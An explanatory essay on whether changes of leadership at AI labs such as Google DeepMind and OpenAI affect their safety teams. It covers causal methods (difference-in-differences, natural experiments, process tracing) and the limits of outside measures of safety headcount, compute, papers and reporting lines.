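# How Changes of Leadership at AI Labs Affect Safety Work

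## Why study safety work when a lab's leadership changes?

Companies that build advanced AI systems employ researchers, testers and policy staff to keep those systems from causing harm. A company's leaders set its safety allocation, meaning the staff, computing power, money and authority that go into making its AI safe. On 5 August 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind Google's Gemini models, and became its chairman. Three weeks later, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a DeepMind group of roughly 90 people would move in early September to the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy.

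Hassabis's departure from the post may have caused the team's move, since new heads often rearrange what their predecessors built. But at least two other explanations fit the same dates. Google may have decided on both changes together, as part of a plan to bring DeepMind closer to the parent company. Or pressure from rivals may have led to both. Cai (2026), in *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, reports that Google had delayed its flagship Gemini model by two months because it lagged behind competitors, and links the reorganisation to the effort to catch up. In either case, the 90 people might have moved even if Hassabis had stayed in charge.

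Whether safety teams depend on a lab's leader matters to anyone who wants to protect their work. If they do, boards and governments have reason to watch appointments closely and to ask for promises that bind a successor. If competition breaks up the teams no matter who is in charge, a sympathetic chief executive can do little to protect them.

### Comparing a lab with itself

Comparing the number of safety staff at different AI labs on a given day is a poor way to study the influence of leaders, because the labs differ in many other ways. DeepMind was founded in 2010, as Hassabis recalled in the memo that Google DeepMind published in 2023, while its competitor Anthropic was founded in 2021. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) points out that Google has its own chips, a cloud business and very profitable products to pay for AI. A younger company has to raise much of that money from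 investors. A firm with a social network also needs more people to deal with abuse and unfair treatment of users than a firm that mostly sells coding tools. Any of these differences could explain why one lab has more safety staff than another, even if the leaders' convictions had no effect.

Economists met the same problem when studying schooling. Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021), a plain-language account of that year's economics prize, reports that among American men born in the 1930s, each additional year of education went with earnings about 7 per cent higher. That does not show that the extra year raised anyone's pay. Some people have a talent for both study and work, and they would probably have earned well with less schooling. Talent is a confounder, something that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome and so makes one look like the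 cause of the other. A weak AI model could be a confounder at a lab, because it might lead to a chief executive's removal and, in the same months, lead the company to shift people and computing power from safety to product work.

Following one lab over time removes some of this confounding. Google DeepMind had the same founding date and parent company in July and September 2026, so neither can explain a change between those months. Statistics teachers call such changes "within variation" and differences between labs "between variation". The course slides *Within Variation and Fixed Effects* note that the individual under study can be a company as well as a person. Mummolo and Peterson (2018) explain in *Improving the Interpretation of Fixed Effects Regression Results* that comparing an individual with itself over time eliminates confounders that do not vary over time, including those that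 nobody has measured. A lab's founding culture, for example, is hard to measure, but it does not confound the comparison to the extent that it stays constant.

Mummolo and Peterson also warn that a researcher who has set aside the differences between units, in this case labs, should ask only about changes that could plausibly happen within one. Such a researcher can reasonably ask what happens to safety work when Google replaces the head of its lab, but the method is of little use for working out what would happen if Google turned into Anthropic.

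It also doesn't control for confounders that change over time. According to Cai, Gemini briefly overtook its competitors in November 2025 but soon fell behind again, so Google's competitive position changed in the same period as its lab's leadership. To separate the two effects, one would need to know what would have happened to safety work had the leadership not changed, which nobody can observe. The best available substitute is the record of a comparison lab whose leadership did not change in that period.

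The standard example of such a substitute comes from fast food. In the early 1990s, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and the economists David Card and Alan Krueger studied whether restaurants employed fewer people as a result. Data from New Jersey alone would not have separated the effect of the wage from everything else happening in the state's economy, so they also followed restaurants just across the border in eastern Pennsylvania, where the minimum wage did not change. Comparing the two groups, they found no loss of jobs from the increase.

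AI labs are harder to use as controls for one another than New Jersey and Pennsylvania are. A regional slump would probably have hurt restaurants on both sides of the border. But when Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model in the spring of 2026, it was a success for Anthropic and a blow to Google, so Anthropic's record over those months is a doubtful guide to what Google would have done with the same leadership. Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* that comparable controls are generally difficult to find. The problem is severe for AI labs because there are only a handful of large ones in the world.

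### Leadership changes as natural experiments

A natural experiment is a change that researchers did not arrange but can study as if it were a test, because something other than the outcome decided whom it affected. Research on schooling and earnings provides a good example. American children could leave school on reaching 16 or 17, depending on the state, and because a whole year's children started school on the same date, those born early in the year could leave with less schooling. On average they did, and as adults they earned less. Talent could not explain the gap, since chance decides when in the year a person is born. Krueger and Joshua Angrist used it to estimate that an extra year of schooling raised earnings by 9 per cent, more than the 7 per cent in the raw figures. Most people would have expected the corrected figure to be lower. A simple before-and-after comparison at an AI lab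 could likewise hide an effect of the new leader as easily as exaggerate one.

Some researchers reserve the term "natural experiment" for cases in which assignment is as good as random. Craig and colleagues define it more broadly, as any event outside the researcher's control that divides a population into exposed and unexposed groups, and they treat near-random assignment as one end of a spectrum. Changes of leadership at AI labs are far from that end, because boards and parent companies replace leaders for reasons that often relate to safety work.

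In February 2021 Google put Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, in charge of its responsible AI research. Fortune (2021) described the appointment as following months of chaos, in which Google had tried to calm employees angry about the departure of Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher. The turmoil in the safety work came before the new leader and helps to explain her appointment. Anyone who measured changes only from Croak's arrival would risk blaming her for earlier damage or crediting her with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

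Craig and colleagues recommend using interviews and documents alongside statistics to find out how some groups, but not others, were exposed to a change. For AI labs, the equivalents are staff memos, press reports and accounts from former staff. These sources are partial and often anonymous, but they are directly relevant to why a leader left.

### Four kinds of leadership change

"Leadership change" covers several kinds of events, and we can learn quite different things from each. A board may remove a chief executive and even reinstate him, as OpenAI's board did with Sam Altman within five days in November 2023. A company may merge two laboratories, as Google did with DeepMind and Google Research's Brain team in April 2023. It may put a new head above existing teams, as Google did when Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the lab's daily operations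 from Hassabis. Or a safety team may lose its own leader while the people above stay, as happened when Jen Gennai left Google's Responsible Innovation team around the start of 2024.

A sudden dismissal is useful to study because it has a clear date. Staff and rivals have had little time to adjust beforehand, so the months before it give a fair picture of the lab under its old leader. If that leader is reinstated, the comparison is harder because the same person runs the company before and after. But there may be a different board, or different employees may be willing to object.

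Mergers change several things at once. When Google Brain and DeepMind merged, Hassabis led the new Google DeepMind, so people from Brain got a new chief while people from the old DeepMind kept theirs. James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, took over what remained of Google Research, which was to continue working on responsible AI among other subjects, according to Fortune (2023). Budgets and reporting lines also shifted, so it is hard to say how much of any later change is due to the new chief. The effects of a merger can also be mixed. Craig and colleagues cite a study of merged urology departments in Denmark, where fewer patients had to return to hospital after the restructuring but patients stayed longer.

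When a lab puts a new head above existing teams, it is often hard to say when the change took effect. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) describes the announcement of 5 August as formalising a shift that was already under way, and five of Cai's sources said that Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year by then. If so, Kavukcuoglu already had influence in July 2026, and comparing that month with September could miss most of the effect.

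The departure of a safety team's own leader is the leadership change closest to the work, and the easiest to misread, since people also leave because their team is already losing influence. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that Gennai's team, Google's main internal watchdog on AI ethics, lost its leader and was restructured. According to BTW Media, 90 per cent of the team's roughly 30 people moved to the trust and safety division, which fights abuse of Google's services, and no layoffs were reported. This is relocation, which means moving safety staff to another part of the company without reducing their number. Relocation can weaken safety work without changing the headcount if the new division gives staff other duties or less access to the models.

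Google also moves safety staff when its leadership hasn't changed. In April 2024, with Hassabis firmly in his post, *Building for our AI future* announced that responsible AI teams would move from Google Research into DeepMind, to be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". The 2026 move took a responsibility team in the opposite direction. A company that rearranges these teams every year or two will sometimes do so shortly after a change of chief by coincidence, so the sequence of August 2026 is weaker evidence than it looks in isolation.

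### Three kinds of safety team

The word "safety" causes confusion because it covers several kinds of work. An alignment team researches how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and its results may take years to reach a product. A catastrophic-risk evaluation team tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and does much of its work in the weeks before a release. A responsible AI team works on fairness, misuse and social harm in AI products. These jobs require different people, and a company can expand one team while it shrinks another.

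Suppose a lab loses 20 alignment researchers and hires 20 people to study bias in its chatbot. Its total safety staff is unchanged, but someone worried about losing control of future systems would call the year a disaster, while someone worried about discrimination would call it a good one. The total doesn't show this difference, so anyone who adds the teams together should state which kinds of safety work it includes. Croak raised a similar problem by asking "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" in 2021, when taking over a field full of disputes about principles.

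Real teams do not always fit one category. The 90 people at DeepMind tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and also studied chatbots' psychological effects on users, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. They were therefore both a catastrophic-risk evaluation team and a responsible AI team. DIGITIMES calls them an "AI safety team" in its headline and a "responsibility team" in the text. A reader who took the headline to mean alignment researchers would misunderstand what DeepMind was giving up. Without a breakdown of the 90 people by task, outsiders cannot tell how much of each kind of work moved.

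### The companies

The main cases come from four companies. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, makes ChatGPT. Google DeepMind makes Gemini and belongs to Google, whose parent company is Alphabet. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and Yann LeCun set up its AI research laboratory in 2013. Microsoft, long OpenAI's most important backer, sells AI under the name Copilot. It has cut safety staff without a change of chief executive, which is evidence against attributing all such cuts to new leaders.

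Labs whose leaders have stayed provide a comparison. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2021, and Dario Amodei has led it ever since. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has also stayed in control since 2023. But xAI has since become part of his rocket company, SpaceX, so it is an imperfect example of a lab without a leadership change.

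## What would make a change of leader a fair test?

Card and Krueger's comparison of New Jersey with Pennsylvania is an example of difference-in-differences. Researchers take the change at the affected unit and subtract the change at comparison units over the same period. If Y is some measure of safety work, such as the share of employees who do it, the estimated effect of a leadership change is:

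effect = (Y after − Y before, at the affected lab) − (Y after − Y before, at comparison labs)

The numbers in this example are invented. Safety staff make up 4 per cent of employees at a lab before its chief executive leaves and 2 per cent a year later. At comparison labs, whose leaders stay, the average share falls from 3 to 2 per cent.

| Invented example | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
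| Affected lab | 4% | 2% | −2 points |
| Comparison labs | 3% | 2% | −1 point |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −1 point |

The estimate is minus one percentage point, not minus two. The calculation assumes that under its old leader the affected lab would have lost one point, as the others did, and ended the year at 3 per cent.

The labs can start from different levels, but the estimated effect depends on whether changes are measured in points or proportions. The comparison labs lost one point, which was a third of their safety share. If the affected lab would also have lost a third of its share under its old leader, it would have ended at about 2.7 per cent, and the estimated effect would shrink to about −0.7 points. Researchers have to decide which measure is better before they look at the result.

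### What the estimate assumes

The most important assumption is parallel trends: without the leadership change, safety work at the affected lab would have changed by as much as it did at the comparison labs. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) gives this definition for two groups and two dates:

E(Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰ | A) = E(Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰)

E means the average, the subscripts mark the dates before (0) and after (1), and A records whether a unit received the treatment, here a change of leader. The superscript 0 marks the value Y would take without the treatment. The equation holds if, without the treatment, Y would have changed by the same amount on average in both groups. More data cannot prove this assumption, because nobody can observe how Y would have changed at the affected lab if its leader had stayed.

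Ordinary growth could break the parallel trends assumption at an AI lab. Suppose the affected lab had planned to double its workforce for a consumer launch, mostly with sales and support staff. The share of its staff working on safety would have halved under any chief executive, even if no safety researcher left. A sudden change in competitive or financial conditions could also break the assumption if it affected one lab more than the rest.

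Researchers usually check whether the labs were already diverging before the change. If the affected lab's safety share was falling half a point a year faster than the others', they might allow that, even without the change, the gap could have moved by up to half a point in either direction afterwards. The estimate of −1 then becomes a range from −1.5 to −0.5. But *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) points out that some or all of an early divergence may come from people reacting to a change they expect.

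Difference-in-differences also assumes no anticipation, meaning that the change of leader does not affect the outcome before it happens. But safety researchers may resign early if they hear that a sympathetic chief executive is leaving. If the affected lab's share had already slipped from 4 to 3.5 per cent by the day of the announcement, using that day as the baseline would give an estimate of −0.5 instead of −1. An outgoing leader might also rush through hiring to protect the team, which would make the later fall look steeper.

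One response is to measure the effect from an earlier date. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) distinguishes the decision to adopt a policy from when it takes effect, and shows that the parallel trends assumption means something different for each. For a leadership change, the date of the decision is often the better starting point. But boards decide in private, and a gradual handover like Kavukcuoglu's may have no single date.

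Finally, the method assumes that a leadership change at one lab does not alter safety work at the others. This assumption fails if safety researchers leave the affected lab and join a comparison lab. If such hires kept the comparison labs at 2.2 per cent instead of 2, the estimate would be −1.2 points instead of −1, because the same people would count as a loss at one lab and a gain at another. Imitation biases the estimate in the opposite direction. If rivals see the affected lab cut safety work without suffering for it and then cut their own, the leadership change has caused part of the decline at the comparison labs, and subtracting that decline understates the effect.

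### Why the reason for the change matters

The parallel trends assumption is easier to defend when the leader left for a reason unrelated to how the lab was doing. Dismissals rarely meet that condition. *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* covers 875 forced and 2,490 voluntary departures at 3,042 firms between 1993 and 2009. It reports that boards were significantly more likely to fire chief executives after bad shocks to the firm's whole peer group, which an executive can hardly control. Bad business conditions are therefore a likely confounder in dismissals. A board may also dismiss a chief executive at an unusually low point, from which the company would have recovered under anyone.

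Economists have tried to avoid this problem by studying leaders who left, or stopped working, for reasons close to chance. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used the deaths of national leaders. Of the 1,108 leaders in their data, from 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 died in office. They excluded 28 assassinations, since conditions in the country may provoke them, and had usable growth data for 57 of the 77 deaths from natural causes or accidents. For each of these 57, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They used data from other countries to adjust for worldwide changes in growth.

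The average change was almost zero, at −0.1 percentage points a year, because growth rose after some deaths and fell after others. In China it averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9 per cent afterwards. Jones and Olken therefore asked whether growth changed by more than usual in either direction. Their statistic J compares the squared changes around leaders' deaths with those that ordinary fluctuations would produce, so it should be about 1 if leaders make no difference. It came out at 1.312. If the qualities of successive leaders are unrelated, the effect θ of a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality follows from:

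θ² = (J − 1) × σ² / T

Here σ is the normal variation in annual growth, about 6 percentage points, and T is the five-year window. The result is 0.312 × 36 / 5, or about 2.25, whose square root is 1.5. So a leader one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, a very large effect. When Jones and Olken moved the deaths to false dates five or six years earlier, they found no unusual changes.

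The effect was larger in autocracies, at 2.1 points, and especially clear where there were no political parties or legislature. There was no detectable effect in democracies. If companies resemble countries in this respect, a new chief executive should matter most at a lab whose board has little power over the post. But the test needs dozens of leaders' deaths to work, and as *Leader Value Added* notes, it gives little information about any particular leader's contribution.

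*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) studied chief executives who went into hospital, using records from 12,753 Danish firms between 1996 and 2012. The same person usually ran the firm before and after, so the comparison separates the effect of the leader's absence from the effects of appointing someone else. Employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 working days that year, against seven for those who weren't admitted. A 10-day hospital stay by the chief executive reduced operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8 per cent of its average level, and the firm also invested less. The effect was about half as large when other senior managers went into hospital.

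Illness isn't entirely random, since a failing business might make its chief executive ill. Bennedsen and colleagues checked for this by looking only at conditions that medical research does not link to stress, and the results held. They also held for the deadliest diseases, since patients are unlikely to postpone treatment for these until business is quiet. The effects were larger at family firms and firms without boards, where power is more concentrated, which matches the pattern in the study of countries.

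In *Managers with and without Style*, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) asked whether chief executives have personal styles that shape a company's policies. *Managers Who Lack Style*, a summary of their earlier working paper posted by Small (2011), describes a sample of 8,615 firms in an American database from 1990 to 2007. They looked at chief executives who left because of death or poor health and, in some parts of the analysis, ordinary retirement. If successors had brought their own styles, company policies should have changed more than usual after these departures. The economists found no significant evidence of abnormal changes in asset growth, investment, debt or profitability.

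However, Fee and colleagues did find abnormally large policy changes after departures that the firm may have chosen. These changes were larger where the firm probably had more candidates to choose from. The researchers suggest that boards anticipate a candidate's approach when they appoint one. If so, a new chief executive could be the one who decided to close a safety team, and the closure could still be what the board wanted. Keeping the old leader might have saved the team for a while, but a board set on the cut could have found another way to make it.

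### Where the studies disagree

Bennedsen and colleagues found that chief executives affect investment and profits, while Fee and colleagues found no sign that replacing them does. Both results can be true if companies need someone working in the top job but can often find a similar replacement. Fee and colleagues' design is more relevant to AI safety, because a new leader has taken over and may want different things from the old one.

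But their null result may not hold for all deaths. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2024) reports that Fee and colleagues studied 109 deaths. It covers 449 deaths at American public companies between 1980 and 2012, of which 152 were sudden. After sudden deaths, average operating performance barely changed, but individual firms' results moved up or down by more than usual. Share prices showed the same pattern. In the four days around the announcement, they fell by at least 13 per cent in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11 per cent in another tenth.

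Jenter and colleagues conclude that good and bad effects cancel out in the average. That cannot fully explain their disagreement with Fee and colleagues, who had also tested for unusually variable policies and found none. The mix of deaths may explain more, because Fee and colleagues analysed sudden deaths together with those that followed a known illness. Jenter and colleagues found no unusual spread in operating performance after deaths from a known illness.

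Economists also disagree about evidence from executives who move between firms. Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed these executives and reported large effects on company policy. *Revisiting managerial “style”* repeated the study and found weaker effects, then assigned the executives' periods in office at random. The random data generally gave results as strong as the real data. The same check would be useful at AI labs, since Google, for example, has also moved safety teams while its leaders stayed.

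These studies measured growth, profits and investment, not safety work. Leaders might have more influence over the resources given to safety, since a chief executive can close a small research team much more easily than a national leader can raise a country's growth rate. But executives also decide investment, and Fee and colleagues found no abnormal changes there. The research on other leaders gives no strong reason to expect that a change of leader at an AI lab would, or would not, affect safety work.

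### Which changes at AI labs are most like chance?

The following order, from most to least like chance, is a judgement about why each kind of change usually happens:

1. A leader's sudden death or serious illness. The timing has little to do with the lab's results or its safety work, though a long illness gives staff time to prepare.
2. A retirement at the usual age or a departure for family reasons. The cause may lie outside the lab, but colleagues often know in advance, and companies sometimes give a personal reason to cover a quarrel.
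3. A merger that a parent company imposes. The parent may care little about what the safety teams were doing, but the same wish to save money or move faster can affect both the merger and the safety budget.
4. The promotion of a new head above existing teams. The company chooses both the moment and the person, often because it wants different priorities. DeepMind's change of chief executive in 2026 belongs here.
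5. A dismissal by the board. Even a sudden one usually follows poor results or a conflict, and at an AI lab the conflict may be about safety.
6. The departure of a safety team's own leader. The team may already be in decline, in which case the supposed effect came before the cause.

A particular event may rank differently from others of its kind. For instance, a parent company might merge two labs because it dislikes one lab's safety policy, and that merger would be less random than most promotions.

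### The limits of a very small sample

Even if the affected lab had been chosen at random, a single case would provide little statistical evidence. Researchers often judge a result by its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the leadership change had no effect. They commonly require a p-value of 5 per cent or less.

A permutation test is a simple way to calculate this probability. With one affected lab and five comparison labs, a researcher calculates the difference-in-differences estimate for the lab that changed its leader, then repeats the calculation treating each comparison lab in turn as the affected one. If leadership made no difference and the labs are otherwise alike, the real estimate is equally likely to take any of the six places in the ranking. It will come first by chance one time in six, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/6, or about 17 per cent, however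 large the change at the affected lab.

Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, give the general lower limit on the p-value as 1/(N₀ + 1), where N₀ is the number of comparison units. They say a result at the 5 per cent level needs at least 20 comparison units, far more than the number of large AI labs.

A more familiar test can produce a much smaller p-value, but it would be misleading. Alvarez and colleagues simulated data with one treated unit, 100 comparison units and no effect. A standard test that should give a false positive 5 per cent of the time gave one 84 per cent of the time. The test estimates random variation among treated units from the differences between them, and a single unit has no others to differ from. *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (2025) notes that the existing alternatives rely on assumptions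 that can be strong in practice. Some estimate this variation from the comparison units instead. For AI labs, that could mean assuming safety shares fluctuate no more at a company of 500 people than at one of 5,000, although a few resignations would change the share much more at the smaller company.

Combining cases can lower the smallest p-value a test can produce. If two of seven labs changed leaders at the same time, there would be 21 possible pairs, so the smallest possible p-value would be 1/21, just under 5 per cent. But the changes at AI labs happened at different times and for different reasons. An average across OpenAI's five-day dismissal and Google's merger of two laboratories would not describe the effect of either.

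### Tracing a single decision

For a single lab, it's more useful to investigate how the decision came about. Political scientists call this process tracing, which Collier (2011) defines in *Understanding Process Tracing* as systematically examining diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. Its tests differ in what they prove when a hypothesis passes or fails them.

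A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing does not prove it. In Collier's example, from the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", the suspect Simpson carried a possible murder weapon, which keeps him under suspicion but does not show that he committed the murder.

Suppose a lab closes its alignment team two months after a new chief executive takes over, and someone suggests that the new leader caused the closure. This is possible only if the new leader could influence the decision before it was made. If board minutes show that the previous management approved the closure before anyone had thought of a successor, the new leader did not cause it. If the decision came later, the new leader may have caused it, but the lab might also have closed the team because it was short of money.

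Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a hypothesis, but failing it does not rule the hypothesis out. In the case of the alignment team, the evidence could be an email showing that the new chief executive ordered the closure against the advice of the finance director, who had already budgeted for the team for another year. Such an email would also weaken the explanation that the lab had run out of money. Failing to find one would be only weak evidence against the hypothesis, since executives give many orders in conversation.

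Collier also describes straw-in-the-wind evidence, which makes a hypothesis only slightly more or less plausible, and doubly decisive evidence, which confirms one hypothesis and eliminates the others. A single piece of doubly decisive evidence is rare in social science, though several tests together may do the same. An angry post by a departing safety researcher would usually be straw-in-the-wind evidence, because the researcher may know how the team was treated but not why the board acted.

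Collier warns that these categories depend on what the investigator already knows and assumes. If a new chief executive complains that safety reviews delay products, the complaint looks like strong evidence of a personal motive. It looks much weaker to an investigator who knows that the previous chief executive made the same complaint every year and kept the team.

Process tracing can show who made a decision and why, but not how much safety work the lab lost. To measure that, and to tell whether work was cut or moved elsewhere, an investigator needs figures for staff, computing power and money from before and after the change.

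## How can outsiders tell whether safety work grew or shrank?

Large AI companies rarely publish figures on their safety work, so outsiders rely on company statements, staff profiles, author lists and former employees' estimates. They can look at how many people work on safety, what share of the staff these people make up, how much computing power they get, what they publish, whom they report to, and whether they can delay a release. Some of these measures can show growth while others show decline at the same lab in the same year.

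### Headcount

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes a scorecard of AI companies about twice a year. For it, the institute surveys companies on roughly how many full-time technical staff work on teams focused mainly on safety research. This is the closest thing to a regular count, but few companies give a number. In the *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), xAI reported four people, three of them safety engineers and one working on product safety. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, said the number was confidential, and OpenAI mentioned several teams without giving their sizes.

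In December 2025, Z.ai reported "20~30" safety staff in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). In the latest edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, Z.ai answered "10+" and no other company gave a number. The first answer covered three teams, including one for post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behaviour after its main training. The second covered a single "Safety Center", and "10+" could mean 11 people or 25. The two answers therefore don't establish that Z.ai lost half its safety staff in those roughly seven months.

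Anyone can check staff profiles on sites such as LinkedIn as often as they like. But people update them late, and a title such as "member of technical staff" doesn't show whether someone works on safety. Former employees know much better who did what, although their knowledge goes out of date once they leave.

Even insiders may struggle to give a single headcount for safety work. Google DeepMind's safety researchers, who reported growth in 2024, considered any figure from 30 to 50 defensible for their teams working on advanced AI, depending on who was counted.

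An incomplete count can still show a trend if it misses the same proportion of people each time. If an outsider finds only two-thirds of a team that shrinks from 30 to 15, the count falls from 20 to 10, and the drop is 50 per cent either way. The comparison doesn't work if the definition changes between counts, as it did with Z.ai.

### Count and share at OpenAI

Calculating the share of staff who work on safety also requires the total number of staff. Listed companies such as Microsoft and Meta report their total workforce every year, but that figure includes many people who have nothing to do with building AI models. Totals for private companies mostly come from occasional statements and press reports.

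*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate that shows how much it matters whether outsiders count safety staff or measure their share of all staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said that about 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI describes as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work. He estimated that only about 16 of them were left by August 2024.

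The group shrank by 14 people, or 47 per cent. Some later accounts put the loss at "more than half", which Kokotajlo's numbers don't support. Meanwhile, OpenAI as a whole grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 in October 2024.

| OpenAI | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI safety staff | about 30 | about 16 | −47% |
| All employees | about 770 | about 1,700 | +121% |
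| AGI safety share | 3.9% | 0.9% | −76% |

The number of AGI safety staff at OpenAI fell by almost half, and their share of all staff fell by about three-quarters. Even if none of them had left, their share would have dropped from 3.9 to 1.8 per cent because OpenAI hired so many other people. To keep the share at 3.9 per cent, OpenAI would have needed about 66 AGI safety staff.

The number of researchers is the better guide to how much research the group could do, since 16 researchers don't become less productive when the company hires salespeople. Their share of the staff is a better guide to their influence in the company, since 16 people may find it harder to influence 1,700 colleagues than 770.

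The larger total comes from two months after Kokotajlo's estimate. If OpenAI had 1,400 employees in August, the share was 1.1 per cent, which would not change the overall conclusion.

The published names offer a rough check on the count. Goldman names ten people who had left, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than humans. Kokotajlo is the eleventh. The Future of Life Institute lists three more departures between February and May 2024: the interpretability engineer William Saunders, the superalignment researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger. The total of 14 equals the difference between 30 and 16. Kokotajlo's list isn't public, so the match may be a coincidence, but it makes the size of the loss plausible.

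Kokotajlo's estimate leaves out staff who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing models, and their number may have grown. After the company dissolved the superalignment team, some of its researchers moved to other teams at OpenAI where they could work on similar projects. It is unclear whether Kokotajlo counted all of them among the 16, or included new recruits. He had been gone for four months by then and was a public critic of the company, so he probably relied on former colleagues for the latest figure. The estimate is good evidence that OpenAI lost many of the people working on long-term risks, but it doesn't show that the company halved its safety work as a whole.

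OpenAI did not respond before publication. In a statement Fortune added a day later, the company said it was proud of its safety record and welcomed debate about the risks, but it did not confirm or dispute the numbers.

### Computing power and money

A company can measure how much computing power its safety researchers use, but outsiders usually hear only promises and complaints. OpenAI promised the superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by 2023. The Future of Life Institute records that when Leike resigned in May 2024, he said the team had lacked computing power. Outsiders can tell from his complaint that the team had less than it wanted, but not how much it had.

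The amount of computing power used for safety can also grow while its share shrinks. If a lab triples its computing power and halves the share that goes to safety, its safety researchers have 50 per cent more than before. The lab also decides what counts as safety work. It could count training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests as safety work or as ordinary product development.

Outsiders can see the money a company gives away more easily than the money it spends on its own safety work. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute created to fund independent research. But a company can announce a grant like this while cutting its own safety budget by a larger amount.

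### Published research

Anyone can count safety papers at any time and compare several companies using the same rules. The Future of Life Institute counts research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or from AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. It leaves out work on improving models' capabilities, papers about hallucinations, and the documents that companies publish with new models.

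| Safety papers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The institute found no such papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. The last column covers only five months, so it doesn't show a fall at any of the companies. At the same pace, Google DeepMind would publish about 17 papers in 2026, more than in any of the three previous years. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled the papers up to July 2025. The institute's staff added the later ones and may have used slightly different criteria for which papers to count.

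OpenAI's papers rose from 2 to 12 in 2024, the year Kokotajlo says the company lost nearly half its AGI safety staff. One likely reason is that research often takes months to appear, so a paper can come out after its authors have resigned. Other teams may also have written some of the papers. A stricter publication policy could reduce the number of papers even if nobody left. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about AGI risks.

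*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) uses a broader category, "safety and reliability". Between January 2020 and March 2025, it counts 255 such papers among 1,272 corporate papers on generative AI, or 20 per cent, and 438 among 3,140 university papers, or 14 per cent. A company that keeps its most valuable technical advances secret publishes fewer papers of other kinds, so the safety share of its papers rises without any extra safety research. The higher corporate share therefore doesn't establish that companies put a larger part of their effort into safety than universities do.

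Author lists can also show who has left. Four papers that the OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 list 29 authors from the company, possibly counting some people twice. Only five still worked there in October 2024. This may partly reflect ordinary turnover, since five years is a long time at a young company and many of its other researchers had probably left as well. A fairer test would compare their departure rate with that of researchers who wrote OpenAI's papers on other subjects in the same years.

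### Reporting lines and the power to delay a release

Companies often announce a new reporting line when they reorganise, and journalists learn of others from staff. Between reorganisations, outsiders may hear nothing about reporting lines for a year or more. In its survey answers for both December 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI named Johannes Heidecke as head of Safety Systems and Mia Glaese as head of Alignment, but did not say whom they reported to.

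The Future of Life Institute also prints OpenAI's list of safety teams and projects. The July list included Preparedness, the company's catastrophic-risk evaluation team, but the earlier list, from December, did not. Preparedness had already worked on the safeguards for GPT-5, which came out before the December survey, so someone comparing the two lists might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had created the team since December.

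A short reporting line may not mean much influence. A safety head who reports to the chief executive might meet with them only once a month, while one who works two levels down in the research division might take part in every decision about training. Both the reporting line and the role in decisions are worth recording, though outsiders can usually find out only the reporting line.

The power to delay a release is probably the most important of these measures for a catastrophic-risk evaluation team, whose tests are of little use if the company can ignore them. Companies describe this power in published safety policies, which they revise every year or so. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership can override them. The Future of Life Institute recommends ending leadership's ability to do so. It also says it is unclear which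 body at Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of the executives.

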